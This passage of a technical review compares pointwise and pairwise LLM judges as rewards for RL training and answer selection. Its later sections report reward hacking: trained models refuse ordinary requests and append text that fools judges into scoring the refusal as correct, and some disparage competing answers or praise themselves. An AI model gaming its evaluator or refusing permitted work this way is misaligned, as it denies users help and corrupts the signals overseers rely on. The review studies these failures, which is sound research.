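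These figures come from one training run per judge, so part of the 2.1-point gain could be due to chance variation in training. Random sampling at test time is unlikely to explain the gain, since the multitask judge's pairwise accuracy varied by only about 0.1 points across eight repeated tests.

In the comparison by Song and colleagues, the multitask judge also had the highest average over RM-Bench, JudgeBench, RewardBench and PPE, at 81.8%. IRPM's pointwise judge, which started from a Qwen model of the same size, averaged 77.2% with one score per answer and 81.4% with eight. Most of the single-score gap came from RM-Bench, where the multitask judge scored 90.3% and IRPM 79.6%. But the two judges were trained on different data, so the judging format can't account for all of that difference.

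## Using each kind of judge to pick answers and train models

To rank eight answers to one prompt, a pointwise judge needs eight runs. A pairwise judge needs 28 runs to compare every pair once, or 56 to compare them in both orders. For 32 answers, the pointwise judge needs 32 runs and the pairwise judge needs 496 or 992. The difference matters most in reinforcement learning, where the judge has to assess a new group of answers to every prompt at every step.

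In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models with both kinds of judge, using eight answers per prompt. A pointwise judge that reasons before scoring used as many processors as the model being trained, and 1,200 steps took about 120 hours. Training with a pairwise judge took roughly six times as long on the same hardware, so 1,200 steps would take about a month.

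### Turning comparisons into rewards

The simplest way to turn a pairwise judge's verdicts into rewards for GRPO is the win rate, which Liu and colleagues used. With $G$ answers in the group, and $o_{ij}=1$ if answer $i$ beats answer $j$ and 0 otherwise,

$$R_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} o_{ij}.$$

Win rates don't measure how much better one answer is than another. If a pairwise judge consistently ranks four answers A, B, C, D, their win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. GRPO turns these into advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whether D is slightly or far worse than C. If a pointwise judge scored the same answers 9, 8.9, 8.8 and 2, the advantages would be +0.61, +0.58, +0.54 and −1.73, and training would mainly discourage D.

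When the answers are about equally good, a pairwise judge usually still picks winners, so training may reinforce differences that are only noise.

Win rates within a group also average one half if every comparison has a winner, however good or bad the answers are. The average reward therefore can't show whether the model is improving. Liu and colleagues tracked progress by comparing the model's answers with GPT-4o's.

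*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), which introduced a pairwise judge called RRM, converts the verdicts into Elo ratings and uses those as rewards. *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (2025), which rates AI agents in the same way, gives the standard rule. Every competitor starts at 1200, and after each comparison between $i$ and $j$,

$$R_i \leftarrow R_i + 32\,(S - E), \qquad E = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}},$$

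where $S$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. The expected result $E$ is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. An answer rated 1300 gains 11.5 points for beating one rated 1200, and loses 20.5 if it is beaten.

Elo ratings put all competitors on one scale, so they can't represent a cycle and can turn one into a misleading reward. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, in that order. Each has a win rate of one half, so rewarding win rate gives all three an advantage of zero. Elo ratings updated after each game, however, end at 1198.5 for A, 1200.7 for B and 1200.8 for C. GRPO divides by their standard deviation, only about 1, so A gets an advantage of −1.41 while B and C get about +0.7. A is penalised only because of the order of the games. Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to all the results at once avoids this and gives A, B and C equal scores.

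### Comparing fewer pairs

Several schemes need far fewer comparisons than a full tournament. The table counts the judge's runs per prompt.

| Scheme | 8 answers | 32 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Score each answer separately | 8 | 32 |
| Compare all pairs in both orders | 56 | 992 |
| Compare all pairs once | 28 | 496 |
| Compare each answer with four others | 32 | 128 |
| Compare each new answer with the best, median and worst so far | 18 | 90 |
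| Compare each answer with a stored reference in both orders | 16 | 64 |
| Compare the others with one answer from the group | 7 | 31 |
| Knockout tournament | 7 | 31 |

(Comparing each answer with four others only saves runs in larger groups. With eight answers, it takes more runs than comparing every pair once.)

In a knockout tournament, the judge compares random pairs of answers and the winners advance. Eight answers need seven comparisons in three rounds. The tournament identifies a winner but doesn't rank the rest. Even with a perfect judge, the second-best answer has a one-in-seven chance of meeting the best in the first round and being eliminated. If GRPO rewarded only the winner, the winner would get an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven −0.38 each, including the second-best. *Reward Reasoning Model* therefore uses knockouts for selecting answers and Elo ratings for training.

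*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a creative-writing model by picking one answer from each group at random and comparing the others with it. An answer gets +1 if it beats this reference in every vote and −1 otherwise. The method, called BRPO, uses these rewards directly as advantages. Averaged over all possible references, the reward equals twice the win rate minus one, so it favours the same answers as a full tournament. The reward from a single reference is much cruder, because if the reference happens to be the best answer, training discourages the second-best as strongly as the worst.

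Jia and colleagues argue that BRPO needs no normalisation because its expected advantage is zero. The expected advantage is zero only if every comparison has a winner. When the votes conflict, neither answer wins, and the average falls below zero. Song and colleagues point out that the performance lost through this shortcut has not been explicitly measured.

*Reasoning Arena* (2026) compares each answer, as soon as the model finishes it, with the best, median and worst of those already available, so the judge can work while the model is still writing other answers. Raw win rates would be misleading because the answers face different opponents, and an answer that serves as the "best so far" may be compared many more times than the rest. *Reasoning Arena* therefore fits Bradley–Terry scores, which account for the strength of each opponent.

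NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) compares all pairs of answers to each prompt to get high-quality training signals. The judge, based on a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, gives each answer a helpfulness score and also produces a ranking. A separate adjustment favours shorter answers, to limit rapid growth in the number of tokens used by the model being trained.

### Picking the best of several answers

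A knockout tournament suits best-of-n selection, but one wrong verdict can eliminate the best answer. If the judge is right in 80% of comparisons, the best of eight answers wins all three rounds about 51% of the time, and the best of 32 wins all five rounds about 33% of the time. Taking a majority vote over five independent verdicts in each comparison would raise these figures to 84% and 74%, but would take five times as many judge runs.

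Voting helps less in practice because a judge often repeats the same mistake. In *Reward Reasoning Model*, the 32-billion-parameter RRM picked a correct answer from 32 candidates 77.4% of the time on average over three sets of questions, and 79.7% with five votes per comparison. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a scalar reward model, did so 55.8% of the time. RRM can reason about each pair before deciding, so the gap doesn't show that comparing answers is better than scoring them separately.

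Jian and colleagues tested pointwise selection with PaTaRM and with scalar Bradley–Terry models trained on the same preference pairs. They used each model to choose among eight answers from Qwen3-4B. AlpacaEval counts wins against GPT-4.1-nano, MT-Bench grades answers out of 10, and InfoBench and IFEval test whether answers follow detailed instructions.

| Chosen by | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | InfoBench | IFEval |
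|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 14.2 | 7.04 | 84.1 | 66.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, 8B | 14.7 | 7.06 | 84.2 | 76.5 |
| PaTaRM, 8B | 20.0 | 7.58 | 87.1 | 78.6 |
| Bradley–Terry, 14B | 15.7 | 7.72 | 85.8 | 75.4 |
| PaTaRM, 14B | 20.3 | 7.59 | 87.8 | 78.6 |

PaTaRM did better in every comparison except MT-Bench at 14B. Using a judge helped less when the answers came from GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model. Randomly chosen answers won 57.9% of AlpacaEval comparisons, answers chosen by either 8B judge won 59.9%, and answers chosen by the 14B judges won 60.3% (Bradley–Terry) and 61.2% (PaTaRM). Jian and colleagues didn't include a pairwise judge.

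### Training with pointwise rewards

Song and colleagues did compare their pointwise judge with pairwise ones in training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on WebInstruct, a collection of questions from many subjects, and changed only the reward model. RRM compared each of the eight answers to a prompt with four others, which took 32 comparisons, while IRPM needed eight evaluations. (The paper's table of settings lists four answers per prompt, so the actual counts may have been lower.)

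Before training, the model answered 47.9% of questions correctly on subsets of MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning. Training with IRPM, a pointwise judge, raised this to 54.0%, more than training with RRM or the scalar Skywork model. IRPM did slightly better than RM-R1, another pairwise judge like RRM, only when it averaged four scores per answer, which raised the result to 56.6%. Both judges then used 32 runs per prompt.

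This result doesn't isolate the effect of the format. RRM was trained on 420,000 preference pairs, RM-R1 on 73,000, and IRPM on 21,000, and the pairs came from different sources.

With IRPM, a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, improved from 53.3% to 65.0% on MMLU-Pro and from 31.3% to 44.9% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A model trained on WebInstruct with access to the correct answers reached 66.6% and 43.4%. IRPM came close to those results without the answers and with a quarter of the questions.

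For the timings, Song and colleagues trained all three kinds of judge from Qwen3-32B on the same data and hardware.

| Judge | Training the judge | Training the model | Total | Judging time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar Bradley–Terry | 21 h | 38 h | 59 h | 133 s |
| RM-R1 (pairwise) | 60 h | 108 h | 168 h | 560 s |
| IRPM (pointwise) | 82 h | 47 h | 129 h | 210 s |

IRPM took 22 hours longer to train than the pairwise judge but saved 61 hours in use, a net saving of 39 hours. A developer who reused IRPM for a second model of the same size would save another 61 hours. The scalar model was much faster than either, so the time saved supports pointwise judging but not written reasoning.

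#### Instructions, mathematics and chat

Jian and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter PaTaRM to train models to follow instructions. Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 40.1% on IFEval and 66.7% on InfoBench. Training with PaTaRM raised these scores to 49.2% and 84.3%, compared with 46.7% and 78.7% for a scalar Skywork model of similar size. Qwen3-14B started at 89.0% and 86.7%, and reached 90.9% and 89.2% with PaTaRM and 89.8% and 87.8% with Skywork.

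Training with PaTaRM also improved accuracy on mathematics more than training with a rule-based reward. For the small Qwen3-0.6B, accuracy on the MATH-500 problems rose from 72.2% to 78.0% with PaTaRM and to 76.4% with the rule. On GSM-8K, a set of school problems, it rose from 77.0% to 81.0% with PaTaRM and to 78.4% with the rule. Jian and colleagues suggest that this is because PaTaRM can distinguish between partly correct solutions, while a rule that only checks the final answer gives every wrong solution the same reward. However, they stopped training at step 96 to save compute, and the rule-based run might have caught up later.

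Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for 250 steps with CE-RM, their 4-billion-parameter judge that writes one list of criteria per prompt. They tested the trained Qwen3-8B on Arena-Hard, where a strong language model compares its answers with a baseline model's.

| Judge used in training | Answers per prompt | Arena-Hard v0.1 | v2, hard prompts | v2, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.5 | 9.8 | 14.4 |
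| CompassJudger1-32B | 4 | 75.0 | 13.4 | 27.1 |
| Separate criteria for each answer | 4 | 71.0 | 12.9 | 37.6 |
| CE-RM | 4 | 75.7 | 16.3 | 42.9 |
| CE-RM, average of four scores | 4 | 78.3 | 17.6 | 48.0 |
| CompassJudger1-32B | 8 | 74.7 | 13.6 | 39.4 |
| Separate criteria for each answer | 8 | 72.1 | 13.5 | 39.9 |
| CE-RM | 8 | 77.6 | 18.2 | 49.1 |

Sharing the criteria helped on all three tests, by 3 to 9 points. Scoring eight answers once worked about as well as scoring four answers four times and took half as many evaluations, though the model had to write twice as many answers. All the judges in this experiment were pointwise.

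### The case for pairwise rewards

*A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (Xu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should use comparisons throughout RLHF, because a scalar reward model's scores may not be comparable across prompts. Its pairwise judge estimates the probability that a new answer is better than a stored reference answer to the same prompt. The method runs the judge with the two answers in both orders and uses the average probability as the reward.

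A probability can't exceed 1, so once an answer clearly beats the reference, further improvements add little reward. Xu and colleagues argue that this stops the model from over-optimising on prompts where it already does well. They used PPO, but GRPO would partly undo the effect because it normalises rewards within each group.

Their pairwise judge was more accurate than the scalar one on two of three test sets (69.5% against 65.8% and 74.4% against 70.9%) and about equal on RewardBench. A 70-billion-parameter model they trained with pairwise rewards scored 52.3 overall on the company's internal tests, against 50.9 with ordinary rewards. On public tests, pairwise rewards raised scores by 4.0 points on KOR-Bench (reasoning with unfamiliar rules), 3.0 on GPQA and 2.4 on IFEval, but lowered the LiveCodeBench (programming) score by 1.5.

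The choice of reference answer also affects performance. In tests with a smaller model, the researchers sampled several answers per prompt and used a pointwise reward model to pick the reference. Final performance was 39.2 with a single random answer, 41.7 with the best of 30 and 41.2 with the best of 50. They suspect that beyond 30, the pointwise model began to pick answers it had scored too highly. The worst of five answers also made a better reference (40.1) than a random one. The researchers attribute this to its steadier quality, which gives the reward a more consistent meaning from prompt to prompt.

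These experiments show that pairwise rewards can work well, but the advantage may not come from the comparison itself. The pairwise version had a reference answer for every prompt, and PPO's value network, which predicts the reward during training, also had access to it. A developer could use the reference with a pointwise judge too, by setting the reward to $\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y^*))$, where $y^*$ is the reference. Xu and colleagues give this formula, but their main experiment uses standard PPO as the baseline.

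Jia and colleagues also report that training with their pairwise judge led to less reward hacking than training with a scalar model. The scalar model encouraged the models being trained to add long explanations of how well their text met the request, even when it didn't. But the pairwise judge also wrote principles and a critique before scoring, which could explain the difference.

### Does accuracy on labelled pairs predict training results?

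Results for PaTaRM and the scalar models trained on its data suggest that some benchmarks predict how well a judge picks answers better than others. The scalar models were more accurate than PaTaRM on RewardBench but usually worse at picking the best of eight answers. RM-Bench, on which PaTaRM led by 8 to 9 points, was a better guide. Hu and colleagues note that earlier work found RewardBench 2 and PPE Correctness informative about later training. In their experiment, however, a large gap in benchmark accuracy led to little difference after training. CompassJudger1-32B averaged 56.5% over five benchmarks, against 77.4% for CE-RM, but with four answers per prompt, the models trained with the two judges scored nearly the same on Arena-Hard v0.1 (75.0 and 75.7).

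Training on preference data can also make a judge more accurate on human preferences while damaging another ability it needs. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied HPSv3, a pointwise model that scores generated images. Preference training had raised its accuracy on human choices between images from 56.6% to 66.8% but lowered its accuracy on tests of counting, position and composition from 89.4% to 76.5%. The researchers trained a new reward model with added pairs, each with one image, a correct description and an incorrect one. The new model was at least as accurate as existing ones on human preferences. On prompts that require exact objects and positions, it outperformed the baseline reward models by an average of 4.0% in best-of-n selection and 5.5% in reinforcement learning.

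Liu and colleagues ran the most direct test, using gpt-oss-120b as a "gold-standard" judge whose scores count as correct by definition. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 judges learned to reproduce those scores. The small judges then supplied rewards for training other models, which the gold-standard judge scored at the end. Because the same judge produced the training labels and the final scores, a bad result can't come from a mismatch between the two.

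The table shows how closely each small pointwise judge agreed with the gold standard (100 is perfect agreement) and how the gold-standard scores of the models it trained changed.

| Small judge | Agreement | Gold-standard scores during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with gold-standard criteria | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Stayed low while the small judge's scores rose |
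| 4B, reasoning first copied from the gold standard | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning first copied from the gold standard | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

Agreement barely predicted which judges would train good models. The 4B judge had the lowest agreement in the table but trained models that the gold standard rated highly, while the 14B judge with criteria had the highest agreement and failed to do so. One likely reason is that researchers measure agreement on ordinary answers, but training produces answers unlike any in the test set.

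Hu and colleagues attribute the gap between benchmark and training results mainly to the dominance of pairwise judging. All the judges in this table are pointwise, so pairwise judging can't be the whole explanation.

### Models that learn to fool the judge

The two successful judges in that table had not really made the models better. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 answers from a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with the 4B judge. In every one, the model refused an ordinary request and added text that led the judge to treat the refusal as right. The gold-standard judge still gave such answers high scores, despite warnings in its instructions.

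The small judge had learned to imitate the gold standard's reasoning, so it probably had the same weaknesses, and both overrated answers that exploited them. Judges that hadn't learned this reasoning had different weaknesses, and the gold standard didn't overrate the answers that exploited those.

The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, where GPT-4.1 compares answers in pairs, the model scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3. CE-RM's largest gains came on this same test, which is a reason for caution about its results. We can't tell from Hu and colleagues' scores alone whether their model wrote better or learned what earns high scores from judges.

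Models can learn to exploit pairwise judges too. In what they call an initial investigation, Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with pairwise versions of their 8B judge. With the non-reasoning version, the gold-standard results again got worse. The reasoning version agreed with the gold standard on 94.8% of pairs. It produced a model that the gold standard rated highly, but that model had also learned to manipulate judges. Some of its tricks made the competing answer look worse, which only works when a judge compares answers.

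On the hard prompts of Arena-Hard v2, the model trained with a pairwise judge scored 86.2%, while the one trained with a pointwise judge scored 39.1%. Arena-Hard also uses a pairwise judge, which gave the first model an advantage, and the pairwise judge used in training was twice as large as the pointwise one (8B against 4B). The gap alone therefore doesn't show that pairwise training teaches more effective manipulation.

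Pointwise and pairwise judges plausibly differ in how much they push a model to exploit them. Once a pointwise judge gives every answer in a group the top score, the advantages are zero and that pressure stops. A pairwise judge keeps choosing winners among equally manipulative answers, so training can continue to refine the manipulation. However, comparing responses with an honest reference answer might expose one that merely praises itself. Neither effect has been tested separately.

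No controlled comparison appears to have settled which format trains better models or is harder to exploit. Liu and colleagues come closest. They used the same gold standard, source of training data and starting model for both formats, but measured progress as a score for one and as wins against GPT-4o for the other. A proper test would train both judges from one base model on the same preference pairs, give them equal compute during reinforcement learning, and have people evaluate the results.
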